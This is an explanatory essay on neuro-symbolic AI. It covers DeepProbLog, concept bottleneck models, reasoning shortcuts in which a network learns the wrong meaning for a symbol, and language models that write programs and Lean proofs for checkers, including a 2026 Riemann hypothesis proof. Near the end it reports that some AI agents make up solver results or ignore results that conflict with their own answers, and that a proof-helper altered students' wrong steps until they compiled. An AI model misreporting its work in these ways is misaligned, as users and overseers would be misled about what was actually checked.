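2. Of the four combinations, only "7 and 2" gives 9. Adding 0.01 to the probability that the left image is a 7 would add 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 to the probability of the correct sum. Adding 0.01 to the probability that the right image is a 2 would add only 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. The left image therefore gets most of the correction.
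3. Ordinary network training then works out how each connection strength affects these digit probabilities, and adjusts the strengths. Since the probabilities for an image must add up to 1, making a 7 more likely makes a 1 less likely.

In symbols, if L is the loss, P is the probability of the correct sum, the pᵢ are the network's digit probabilities and w is a connection strength, then

dL/dw = ∂L/∂P × Σᵢ (∂P/∂pᵢ × ∂pᵢ/∂w)

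The program supplies ∂P/∂pᵢ, which is easy to compute because the program calculates P using only additions and multiplications. The network supplies ∂pᵢ/∂w.

Once the network recognises digits, programmers can reuse it. The original paper, *DeepProbLog* (2018), includes a program for multi-digit numbers, which multiplies the running total by ten before adding each new digit. Manhaeve and colleagues note that the network needs no further training for this. A person can read the new rule to confirm that it is correct, which nobody could do for a network that had learned to add long numbers directly.

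People can also read some of what the system learns. In another example, Manhaeve and colleagues replace some of the training sums with random numbers and add to the program a fact that represents such errors. Training then estimates the fact's probability, which people can read as the share of the data that is wrong.

Abductive learning trains a similar system without calculating derivatives through the rules. If the network's best guess is "1 and 2" but the correct sum is 9, the system searches for the closest pair of digits that adds up to 9 and trains the network as if that pair were right. Both "7 and 2" and "1 and 8" change only one digit, so the choice between them depends on how the developers define closeness.

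According to Marconato and colleagues, systems like DeepProbLog give a probability of zero to any answer that contradicts the rules and the predicted concepts, so DeepProbLog can't add 1 and 2 and get 4. Mättas and colleagues stress that guarantees in this field cover particular properties under particular assumptions. Here the program guarantees the arithmetic, but the sum is right only if the network has recognised the digits. Calculating exact probabilities can also take a lot of computation, because the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of concepts.

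### Concept bottleneck models

A DeepProbLog programmer has to know the rule in advance. For many tasks nobody can write one, although experts can name the features that matter. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh et al., 2020) describes a system for such cases. A network first predicts a set of concepts that people have chosen, such as whether an X-ray shows bone spurs. A second part computes the answer from those predictions alone. Both parts learn from data, so nobody has to write a rule, but people must label the concepts in the training images.

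Suppose a model scores the severity of arthritis in a knee as 2 × (bone spurs) + 2 × (narrowed joint), where each concept has a value from 0 to 1. For one X-ray, the network predicts 0.9 for bone spurs and 0.3 for a narrowed joint, so the score is 1.8 + 0.6 = 2.4. A radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image. She sets that concept to 0, and the score falls to 0.6. She has corrected the answer without knowing how the network works. Koh and colleagues report that such corrections can substantially improve accuracy.

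Correcting a concept changes the model's answer only because the model computes the answer from the concepts alone. Koh and colleagues compare this with two similar designs. In one, a network predicts the concepts and the answer separately from the image, so changing a concept has no effect on the answer. In the other, the answer depends on both the concepts and the image. If the radiologist marks the bone spurs as absent in that design, the image may still raise the score, and she can't tell how much of the score depends on the concept.

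Koh and colleagues also note that correcting the model's value for bone spurs shows the radiologist how the model's answer depends on that value, but not whether removing the spurs from the patient's knee would improve the arthritis.

The second part determines how much of the model a person can read. The formula above is easy to follow. If the second part is another network, the radiologist can still change a concept and see how the score changes, but she can't follow the steps in between.

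*Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) compares training the two parts separately with training them together. In separate training, the second part learns from the true concepts, but in use it receives the network's uncertain predictions. In joint training, both parts learn from a loss that combines errors in the concepts with errors in the answer. Koh and colleagues found that the choice involves a trade-off between accuracy with corrections and accuracy without them.

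A radiologist is unlikely to have time to check every concept in every image, so a later paper, *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, tests methods for choosing which concepts a person should check and correct.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes models in which each concept has its own internal value, and a small component uses that value to predict whether the concept is present. The value can fall outside the range 0 to 1, so no number obviously means "present". In practice, developers use the 95th percentile of the values found in the data for "present" and the 5th percentile for "absent". The paper argues that these values can carry more information than the concept they are named after, and it proposes a training method that limits each value to information about its own concept.

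### Where the trace begins

MYCIN's traces began with facts that a physician had observed and typed in. In a combined system, a network supplies those facts, and the trace explains only the steps after the network has produced its symbols. If the user of the digit program asks why the left image is a 1, the trace shows only that the network gave it a probability of 0.9.

Those later steps may need the least explanation. Suppose a network recognises 98% of digits correctly, and the program adds two five-digit numbers. If errors are independent, the network will get all ten digits right about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). The addition never fails, so every wrong sum comes from the network's digit recognition, which the trace doesn't cover.

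The trace can still help people find such errors. A user who sees "1 + 2 = 3" next to an image of a 7 will notice the mistake, even without knowing what caused it. But this depends on the user being able to judge the symbol independently. Anyone can check a digit, and a radiologist can check for bone spurs, but nobody can look at a mammogram and confirm that its risk score should be 0.83. Premise 5 is therefore most plausible for systems whose concepts users can check themselves.

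The choice of concepts also determines how much the trace explains. For example, a network in a lending system might predict the concept "unsuitable applicant", and a rule might then reject all unsuitable applicants. The trace would be complete but worthless, because the network would have made the whole decision. A system that predicts "low savings" and "client for under three years" leaves more of the decision to the rules. More detailed concepts generally make a trace more informative, but someone has to define them and, in a concept bottleneck model, label them too.

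*A Survey on Neural-symbolic Learning Systems* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) calls combined systems "gray-box" because they lie between opaque networks and transparent symbolic programs. DeepProbLog is more accurately described as having a transparent part, the logic program, and an opaque part, the neural network. Researchers can try to explain the network with methods they use on other networks, such as rule extraction, but those methods are no more reliable when the network is connected to a logic program. Naming the concepts a network learns may not help either. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) found that learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input.

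The designs compare as follows:

| Design | What a person can read | What stays opaque | What the design guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the training loss | The rules, and in an LTN how far the network satisfies them on given data | How the network reaches each answer | Nothing about new inputs |
| Constraints in the output layer | The constraints | How the network chooses among the permitted answers | No answer breaks the constraints |
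| Network feeding a logic program | The program, the probabilities it receives, and each step from them to the answer | How the network turns the input into symbols | The answer follows from the rules and the network's symbols |
| Concept bottleneck model | The predicted concepts, and the second part if it is simple | How the network predicts the concepts, and the second part if it is a network | The input affects the answer only through the values in the bottleneck |

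## When a symbol does not mean what its name says

The network in a combined system can learn the wrong meaning for a symbol and still lead to the right final answer in every training and test case. The system is then accurate and its rules are readable, but its explanations are false, which is worse than misreading an occasional digit. This is the most serious technical objection to premise 5, because developers normally find a network's errors by testing the answers, and those tests cannot reveal this one.

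### How symbols get their meaning

In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI, argued that a suitably organised system of symbols has everything it needs for intelligent action. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad objected that nothing inside such a system connects its symbols to the world. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) recounts his comparison of such a system to a Chinese dictionary written only in Chinese. Someone who knows no Chinese can look up a word, then the words in its definition, and go on forever without learning what any of them refers to. *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) quotes Harnad's description of the symbols' meaning as "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". The symbol grounding problem is the problem of giving symbols a meaning that does not depend on an outside interpreter. MYCIN could work without a solution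 because the physician who typed in the facts supplied the link to the world.

Harnad's own solution was to combine symbolic and connectionist AI. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), he thought that representations derived from the senses could fix the meaning of a basic set of symbols, which a system could then combine to build all its other symbols. A purely symbolic system lacks the link to objects, while a purely connectionist one has the link but cannot combine names systematically. Systems like DeepProbLog, in which a network supplies the symbols for a logic program, follow much the same plan, which works only if the network attaches each symbol to the right thing.

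*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues, uses Harnad's distinction between discrimination and identification to explain what can go wrong. A system discriminates between horses and cats if it gives them different symbols. It identifies horses only if it gives them the symbol that people use for horses. Training on final answers often requires some discrimination but may not require identification.

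### A car that stops for the wrong reason

The overview's main example is a self-driving car with the rule "if there is a pedestrian or a red light, stop". A network takes an image from the car's camera and outputs yes or no for two concepts, "pedestrian" and "red light". The rule turns these outputs into an action. Developers usually train such a system on images paired only with the correct action, because paying people to mark every pedestrian and light is expensive.

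The network's two outputs have their names only because a programmer typed them into the rule. Training does not use the names and only adjusts the network until the car stops and goes when it should. Suppose the "red light" output comes on for both red lights and pedestrians, and the "pedestrian" output never comes on. The car still does the right thing in every scene, so training does not correct the outputs. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) calls this a reasoning shortcut, in which the system fits the training answers as well as any system could, but its concepts do not match the true ones.

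When the light is green and a woman crosses the road in front of this car, the car stops. Its trace lists a red light, the rule it triggered and the decision to stop. The trace is faithful, since the "red light" symbol did trigger the rule, but a passenger who reads it will wrongly believe that the light was red.

Suppose the developers reuse the network in an ambulance and add an exception that lets the vehicle pass a red light in an emergency if no pedestrian is present. The same woman steps into the road. The network detects a red light but no pedestrian, so the ambulance drives on. The rules are correct, and the program applied them correctly. An engineer could even have proved beforehand that the ambulance always stops when "pedestrian" is true, but, as with a misstated theorem, the proof would not establish what the engineer meant to prove.

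The same could happen in a factory. Suppose a company trains a neural network to inspect welds with the rule "reject the weld if it is porous or cracked", and labels each weld only as passed or failed. The network could learn to report every crack as porosity. It would still reject the right welds, but it would recommend that the welder slow down, which is a remedy for porosity, not cracks.

### Counting the wrong meanings

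The car's rule is so simple that one can count every way of getting the concepts wrong without getting an action wrong. There are four kinds of scene:

| What is in the scene | Correct action | Concepts the network could report without changing the action |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Go | Neither |
| Pedestrian only | Stop | Pedestrian only, red light only, or both |
| Red light only | Stop | Pedestrian only, red light only, or both |
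| Both | Stop | Pedestrian only, red light only, or both |

The empty scene allows one choice of concepts and each of the other three scenes allows three, so 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings from scenes to concepts give the correct action every time. Only one of them identifies the objects correctly in every scene. The other 26 include one that swaps the two names and one that reports both objects whenever either is present.

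Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, give the general formula. If n(y) different combinations of concepts lead to the answer y, and the training data cover every combination, then

number of mappings that fit = the product, over all answers y, of n(y)ⁿ⁽ʸ⁾

For the car, this is 1¹ × 3³ = 27. The formula assumes that the network can learn any mapping and that it always outputs the same concepts for the same kind of scene. If it can also divide its confidence between several mappings, there are infinitely many more.

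The number of mappings that fit the rule grows very fast. Suppose a system reads three binary digits and the rule checks whether an odd number of them are ones. Four of the eight combinations lead to each answer, and each combination can be mapped to any of the four that share its answer, so 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 mappings fit. Real tasks are much bigger. A standard set of driving images has 21 yes-or-no concepts, which could form about two million combinations, but only four yes-or-no actions, which could form 16. Many combinations of concepts must therefore lead to the same actions.

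### Four causes

Marconato and colleagues trace shortcuts to four features of the training problem: the rules, the data, the loss and the kinds of mapping the network can learn.

The rules determine how many combinations of concepts give the same answer. If the car had a different action for each of the four scenes, every wrong concept would produce a wrong action, and training would correct it. But under the rule "pedestrian or red light", swapping the two concepts doesn't change the action.

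Gaps in the training data can allow shortcuts that the rule would otherwise exclude. In one of the overview's examples, a network reads handwritten digits one at a time, and its training set contains only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6, and both sums would still be right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 removes every wrong reading, because 5 + 5 = 10 fixes the meaning of 5 and the other sums then fix the remaining digits. But full coverage doesn't always help, since all 27 mappings for the car fit a training set that contains every kind of scene.

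The loss matters because it usually measures only the final answers. The last cause is the network's flexibility. If the network sees the whole image, a pedestrian can affect its "red light" output. A more restricted design might prevent this.

More data of the same kind, or a separate test set, will not reveal a shortcut, because a shortcut produces no wrong answers. Ordinary recognition errors do show up in the answers, since a system that sometimes misreads a 7 gets some sums wrong. A shortcut becomes visible only when someone checks the concepts themselves, or when the rules or conditions change.

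### How often it happens

Marconato and colleagues tested whether networks learn shortcuts in practice by training three kinds of system (DeepProbLog, Logic Tensor Networks and one using the semantic loss) on the three-digit task and on adding two handwritten digits. The training data covered every combination, and the researchers kept only models that fitted the answers almost perfectly. On the three-digit task, every model learned a shortcut. On addition, 97% of the DeepProbLog models, 83% of those using the semantic loss and all the Logic Tensor Networks learned one. The networks processed both images at once, so they could, for example, swap the two digits without changing the sum.

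The same study then used networks that read each digit separately, but trained them on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, in which the digits were either both even or both odd. This lets a network confuse even digits with odd ones and still get the right sum, for instance by reading 4 + 8 as 5 + 7. The study measured performance with the F1 score, which here runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a system finds most true cases and raises few false alarms. DeepProbLog scored 85.1 for the sums but 0.1 for the digits, and Logic Tensor Networks scored 98.1 and 0.3.

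These tasks were designed to allow shortcuts, so they show how bad the problem can get but not how common it is. The results on real driving scenes are less extreme, with DeepProbLog scoring 71.4 for the actions and 39.4 for the concepts. Some of the shortfall in the concept score comes from objects that are hard to see and from poor labels. Training the system on the true concepts as well raised that score only to 60.5, so shortcuts may account for roughly the 21-point difference.

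However, learning the true concepts reduced the score for the actions from 71.4 to 68.2, so the system scored higher when its explanations were less truthful. The loss is small, but it counts against premise 5, because developers had to give up some performance to get more interpretability.

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, present rsbench, a set of tests for this fault. One uses computer-generated street scenes, and it includes an emergency rule like the ambulance's. These are the average F1 scores over ten runs, converted to a scale from 0 to 100:

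| System | Actions, normal rules | Concepts | Actions, emergency rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 80 | 49 | 62 |
| Logic Tensor Network | 82 | 46 | 72 |
| Concept bottleneck model, with some concept labels | 60 | 61 | 45 |
| Ordinary network | 93 | 44 | 47 |
| Network using CLIP, a model trained in advance on images and captions | 90 | 43 | 81 |

Every system did worse under the emergency rule, as expected from the driving example. But the ordinary network's performance fell far more than that of the two systems with rules, so shortcuts are not a reason to leave the rules out. The network using CLIP had the smallest drop despite having the lowest concept score, so a low concept score doesn't by itself predict a large drop. The concept scores of the last two systems are also less reliable, because these systems don't report concepts and the researchers had to estimate the concepts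 from internal values.

On a puzzle about shapes and colours in the same benchmark, DeepProbLog scored 87 for answers and 25 for concepts. On the sums of even and odd digits, it scored 94 for answers and 6 for concepts.

### Remedies and their costs

For the car, one can work out exactly how much each remedy helps:

| What the developers add | Mappings that still fit |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 27 |
| The true concepts for one of the three "stop" scenes | 3² = 9 |
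| The true concepts for two of them | 3 |
| The true concepts for all three | 1 |
| A requirement that the concepts be enough to rebuild the scene | 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 |
| That requirement, and the true concepts for one "stop" scene | 2 |
| A separate detector for each concept | 1 |

**Concept labels** are the most direct remedy, but Marconato and colleagues point out that the number needed to exclude every shortcut grows in proportion to the number of possible concept combinations. With 21 concepts, that could mean labelling millions of kinds of scene. Developers could have a vision model produce the labels, but according to the overview, such models misidentify even some basic concepts. A method by Andolfi and Giunchiglia needs only a few labelled examples of each concept and makes the network classify new images by their similarity to these. In theory, this can reduce the number of shortcuts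 as much as full labelling, provided that images of the same concept form clear clusters inside the network. In practice, the overview reports that neither this method nor ordinary concept labels prevented all shortcuts on the real driving scenes.

Developers can also add rules, such as the overview's suggestion that a light cannot be red and green at once. If the training images include pedestrians in front of green lights, a network that labels pedestrians as red lights will then break this rule. Adding a rule takes little effort where a suitable one exists, but nobody can add one to arithmetic without changing what addition means.

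**Training on several tasks at once** has a similar effect, because the concepts must satisfy all the rules together. In the 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues trained systems on a few pairs of digits. Systems that learned only addition scored zero for the digits, those that learned only multiplication scored between 38 and 78, and those that learned both scored at least 98.

Choosing tasks and examples takes care, because a shortcut is easy to overlook even in a problem with four digits. For the training set with only 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, the overview shows that also asking which digit is larger still allows some wrong readings. It recommends asking for the product and states that only the correct reading then remains. This isn't quite right for those two examples, because a network that reads every 4 as a 5 and every 5 as a 4 also gets both the sum and the product right. Adding a third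 example, such as 4 and 2, would leave only the correct reading.

**Reconstruction** adds a second network that tries to rebuild the input from the concepts. If the car reports "red light" for both a pedestrian and a red light, the second network lacks the information to rebuild the right one, so training penalises this mapping. Swapping the two names loses no information, so reconstruction doesn't prevent that shortcut. The method also needs an input that a network can rebuild from a few concepts, which may be practical for a single digit but hardly for a photograph of a street.

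**Separate detectors** are the most effective remedy in the table. If the "pedestrian" output can depend only on whether there is a pedestrian, and the "red light" output only on whether there is a red light, the empty scene forces both detectors to stay off when their object is absent. The scene with only a pedestrian then forces the pedestrian detector to turn on, and the scene with only a red light does the same for the red light detector, so only the correct mapping remains. In the experiments with complete data, reading each digit separately reduced the share of models with shortcuts to zero.

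This guarantee depends on the data. If pedestrians appear in training only when there is also a red light, a pedestrian detector that never comes on fits every example, because the light always stops the car. Such a car could hit someone crossing at a green light. Some rules allow shortcuts even with separate detectors and complete data. If a system only has to decide whether two binary digits differ, it can read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 and still answer correctly.

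Separating the detectors is also much harder in a photograph than in a pair of digits, because the system must first divide the scene into objects. Developers can use an existing object detector, but its mistakes then enter the system. Someone also had to train that detector on labelled objects, so using it partly moves the work of labelling elsewhere.

Combining remedies often works better than using one. On the even and odd digits, DeepProbLog's score for the digits stayed at 0.1 when the researchers added concept labels alone. It rose to 88.0 when they also encouraged the network to use a wide range of concepts, and to 96.2 when they added reconstruction as well. But the same three remedies raised the score of the system using the semantic loss to only 47.2. Marconato and colleagues conclude that no general recipe exists.

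### Reporting doubt about a concept

If developers can't remove a shortcut, they may still be able to warn users about it. But *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) found that current combined systems are highly confident even in concepts they have learned wrongly. A confidence score of 0.99 next to "red light" would therefore mislead the passenger further.

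BEARS replaces the single network with several, and trains them to fit the same answers using concepts that differ as much as possible. One network might label both pedestrians and red lights "red light", while another labels both "pedestrian". All the networks have to give green lights the same label, because a mistake would produce wrong actions. The system then averages their outputs. When a pedestrian appears, it gives a probability of 0.5 to "red light only" and 0.5 to "pedestrian only". Both possibilities require the car to stop, so the system is still certain about that action, but the user can see that it can't tell which object is there.

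The averaging has to keep whole combinations together. Many systems store a separate probability for each concept and treat the concepts as independent. They would record 0.5 for "red light" and 0.5 for "pedestrian", and calculate a 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 probability that neither is present. Their confidence in stopping would fall to 0.75, even though every network in the group had full confidence in stopping. A newer method, NeSyDM, avoids this problem with a single network that fills in the concepts step by step. The overview reports that NeSyDM's confidence figures are at least as well calibrated as those of BEARS.

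BEARS doesn't correct any concept, and it requires training more networks, though the overview reports that five to ten are enough. Its main practical benefit may be saving labels. Developers can ask people to label only the concepts the networks disagree about, which fixes shortcuts with fewer labels than choosing concepts at random or by a single network's confidence.

Reporting uncertainty honestly does a lot to support trust. A passenger who sees "pedestrian or red light, unsure which" gets a less complete explanation than one who sees "red light", but has not been misled.

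### When a concept carries extra information

Concept bottleneck models, which compute their answer from named concepts, have a related fault called concept leakage. A concept's name may be correct, but its score also carries information about something else.

Suppose the model that scores knee arthritis as 2 × (bone spurs) + 2 × (narrowed joint) has no concept for swelling, although severity also depends on it. If developers train both parts of the model together, the network can improve the answers by giving spurs a value of 1.0 in swollen knees and 0.7 in other knees. A radiologist would read both values as "spurs present", and testing the concept with a threshold of 0.5 would find no errors. But spurs add 2.0 to the severity score in swollen knees and 1.4 in other knees, and the difference of 0.6 comes entirely from swelling.

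The explanation is then wrong about how much the spurs matter. Corrections can also go wrong. If the radiologist confirms the spurs in a knee without swelling by changing 0.7 to 1.0, the severity rises by 0.6, although she has added no new information about the knee. Passing on only a yes or no for each concept would stop the spur score from carrying information about swelling in this way, but it would also discard any real uncertainty about whether the spurs are there. It would probably reduce accuracy too, because the model was using the swelling to get better answers. Adding swelling as its own concept would be better, if the developers knew it was missing.

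Leakage is harder to detect than the car's mistake. Comparing "red light" with actual red lights exposes a shortcut at once, but a leaking concept can pass the same comparison. To find leakage, a tester has to check whether the concept's score varies with anything other than the concept itself.

Models that learn their second part from data have another problem, which the 2026 overview calls a joint reasoning shortcut. Marconato and colleagues describe a model that has to decide whether two digits add up to an odd number, but never sees an even digit followed by an odd one in training. Suppose it correctly gives each odd digit a 1 and each even digit a 0, and then learns to subtract the second value from the first. It will be right on every training pair, but for a 2 followed by a 3 it will answer −1 instead of 1. Concept labels would not have prevented this, because the model had already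 learned the right concepts. But if the second part is as simple as a subtraction, a person can read it and see the mistake.

### Why the fault can be found

Defenders of combined systems can fairly answer this objection by pointing out that researchers can define the fault precisely, count the ways it can arise and sometimes prove that it is absent. The countrss tool in rsbench does the counting before anyone trains a model. It considers mappings in which each output depends on a single concept, though perhaps the wrong one. For the rule about an odd number of ones among three digits, Bortolotti and colleagues report that 24 such mappings fit if the data cover every case, and 192 if they contain only one example. Developers can use these figures to decide which data to collect. For larger tasks, the tool estimates the number. Takemura and colleagues (2026) have also developed a method that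 checks whether any shortcut exists.

Wang, Tsamoura and Roth proved a general result for systems that use the same network to read each part of the input separately. If the rule gives a different answer for each repeated value, as addition does for 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and so on up to 9 + 9, then reducing errors in the answers must eventually reduce errors in the concepts too. The guarantee is fairly loose, because for two digits the limit on the concept error is proportional to the square root of the answer error, and the square root of 1% is 10%. Still, the proof shows that ordinary training can ground symbols correctly under conditions that a developer can check.

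Some uses of a combined system don't require correct concepts. The overview points out that a system with a shortcut is still as accurate in familiar conditions and still follows its rules. A company that wants only those benefits can ignore the problem, but it can't offer the trace as an explanation.

For anyone who wants explanations, checking concepts takes much less work than training on them. A safety inspector could collect a hundred images of pedestrians at green lights and see how often the car reports a pedestrian. If it reports red lights instead, the inspector has found the fault without having to understand the network. Developers without labelled images can train several models and compare their concepts. Disagreement among models that all give the right answers reveals a shortcut, although agreement doesn't rule one out.

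An ordinary network can also confuse pedestrians with red lights, and Bortolotti and colleagues note that a single internal unit might respond to both. But the network has no output called "pedestrian" to test, so researchers would first have to find where it represents pedestrians, if it does at all. A combined system names its concepts, so people can check them against the world, though until someone does, a name shows only what the programmer intended.

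## Language models that write programs and proofs for a checker

In the combined systems described so far, people write the rules or name the concepts, and a network supplies the facts. In the most widely used combination today, a language model writes the symbols itself, as a program, a logical query or a mathematical proof, and conventional software runs or checks them. A simple example is a chatbot that writes a few lines of Python to add up a customer's repayments.

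### From a question to an answer

The survey *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the usual method, in which the model translates a problem from ordinary language into a formal language and a symbolic solver works out the answer. Suppose a loan contract contains the clause "If a payment is late and the customer gave no notice, the bank may charge a fee." A customer who paid late but gave notice asks a chatbot if this clause settles whether the bank may charge her.

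1. The model writes the clause as "(late and not notice) implies fee", where "fee" means that the bank may charge one. It adds two facts, that "late" is true and that "notice" is true.
2. The solver looks for a way to make all these statements true while "fee" is false. If there were none, "fee" would have to follow. It then tries the same with "fee" true. Both attempts succeed, because the clause covers only customers who gave no notice, so neither answer follows.
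3. The model puts the result into words: the clause does not settle the question.

The solver's steps really do produce the result, which is more than one can assume of a model's written reasoning. The trouble is in the steps around the solver. *Position: Certified Correctness in Neural Constraint Reasoning Requires Symbolic Integration* (2026) cites earlier findings that leading AI agents sometimes make up an answer instead of calling the solver, translate the problem wrongly, or ignore a result that conflicts with what they would have answered anyway. If one adds bugs in the solver, errors can enter in four places:

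| Step | Possible error | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The model calls the solver | It makes up a result instead | A log of the solver's runs |
| The model translates the question | The formula means something else | A person comparing the formula with the clause |
| The solver works out the answer | The solver has a bug | A second solver, written independently |
| The model reports the result | It ignores or misstates the result | The solver's own output |

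The paper recommends that the solver run under fixed conditions rather than when the model chooses, and that the system treat the solver's result as final. This would stop the model from making up or ignoring results, but it would not prevent translation errors. If the model translates "if" as "only if", it will tell the solver that the bank may charge a fee only in this case. The solver will then prove that the customer owes nothing. The proof is valid, but it relies on a restriction that isn't in the clause, and another clause might allow the fee.

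Checking a proof is easier than finding one, as a solver must. The model supplies a complete proof, and the checker only confirms that each step is valid. The model can guess, make mistakes and try thousands of times, because the checker rejects every faulty attempt.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. It states that every zero of the function has real part 1/2, apart from the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on.

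The claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which people and AI models write mathematics for a computer to check. There was no paper for people to read. Alpöge's explanation, which Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, was that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A day later, the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

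Lean relies on a small program called the kernel to check that every step of a proof follows, by the rules of Lean's logic, from definitions, axioms and earlier results. Nobody has to trust Claude, or the rest of Lean's software, as long as the kernel works. But the kernel can have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a short spike in the number found in 2026, when AI models had become very good at finding them. Lean's developers recommend running several checkers by different programmers, because a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. Breitner also wrote a checker, con-leche, with a mathematical proof that it can never accept a false statement.

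These checkers are fast. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that con-leche checked the proof's 1,468,418 definitions and theorems in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a large computer. A person reading one line a second, day and night, would need more than six months just to read the 17 million lines.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a shorter version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, checked both versions and found that they prove exactly the same theorems. The shorter version has less than half a percent of the original's lines, but it is still code, not an explanation. Rubinstein is also writing a guide for mathematicians with the help of AI. The 265-page draft of 22 November reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler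 claims, but it doesn't fully prove any of them and relies on the Lean code for what is missing.

Mathematicians can therefore be sure that the hypothesis is true while they are still working out why, because the checkers would have rejected a faulty proof. The proof is also entirely symbolic. Every line has a defined meaning and the trace is complete, but it is useless as an explanation for the same reason as a random forest's 5,000 conditions. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling its ideas to take years. Mathematicians already have grounds to believe the result, but they want to understand the proof because that may lead to new mathematics.

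### What people still have to read

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement. Only people can confirm that the statement means what they think it does. Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis fits on one line:

for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, and s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2

Even this statement takes care to read. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so the formula needs n + 1 to give −2, −4, −6 and so on. The condition s ≠ 1 is there because the zeta function is undefined at 1 in ordinary mathematics, but a Lean function must return a value for every input.

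Loeffler and Stoll published a formal statement of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), more than a year before the proof appeared. Experts had vetted Mathlib's version, so nobody could have tailored it to the proof. After the release, two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly this statement.

The axioms also need checking. Lean lets users add their own, so someone could add the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and "prove" it in one step. Sutherland's list shows that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Roughly, these let users treat statements that imply each other as equal, choose an element from any non-empty collection, and treat related objects as equal.

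Definitions are easier to misread. The natural numbers include no negative numbers, so Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0. The rule a − b + b = a therefore fails for a = 2 and b = 3, because the left side is 0 + 3 = 3. Stating such a rule by mistake does little harm, since people who try to prove it will fail and look again. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, gives a similar example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), where a natural way to write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean is false because it allows all three numbers to be 0.

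A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. Suppose a bank wants proof that its software never lets customers overdraw, and a programmer writes this as "deposits − withdrawals ≥ 0", with both amounts as natural numbers. The statement is true of any software, because subtracting natural numbers in Lean never gives a negative result. If a customer deposits €2 and withdraws €3, Lean calculates a balance of 0. The kernel will accept a one-line proof, but the bank will have learned nothing about its software.

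The Riemann hypothesis is an easy case because Mathlib already contained everything the statement needed. Buzzard's Xena post describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture that depends on more than 10,000 further lines of code. He also looked at the mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed so.

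### How often models mistranslate

When a model writes both the formal statement and the proof, mistranslation becomes the main risk. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) reports an audit of 59 translations of mathematical statements into Lean. A majority of the human judges considered 47 of them faithful, or about 80%. The published counts imply that six of the other twelve didn't compile and six did. The six that compiled are more worrying because Lean would not have exposed them.

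One of the 47 also turned out to be wrong, although the judges had read the translation and approved it. It used Mathlib's term HasSum to say that a series adds up to a certain total. For real numbers, HasSum requires the terms to give the same total in any order, which the original statement did not assume. The series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … adds up to about 0.69 in that order, but rearranging its terms can change the total, so the translated theorem doesn't cover it.

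Proving a formal statement doesn't ensure that it matches the original. *FormalEvolve* (2026) audited formal statements that had complete proofs and found severe mismatches with the originals for all three translation methods it tested.

Translation seems to be least reliable when a proof step is wrong, which is when a check would be most useful. *LeanSide* (2026) presents a system that helps students by translating each step of their proofs into Lean. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (about 2%), but for 22 of 117 incorrect steps (about 19%). One main cause was that some mistaken steps would not compile, so the system revised them until they did and corrected the students' mistakes in the process. The developers had instructed the model to preserve the meaning of wrong steps, but a student could still receive approval for an argument she hadn't made.

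Results can be much worse outside mathematics. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) surveys systems that turn business problems, such as planning deliveries, into programs for a solver. In tests that combined several requirements, 91.1% of the programs by DeepSeek-V3.2 gave the solver a problem it could solve, but only 0.5% described the right problem. Error messages help fix the code but don't reveal a forgotten requirement, because a program that leaves out a truck's weight limit still runs without errors.

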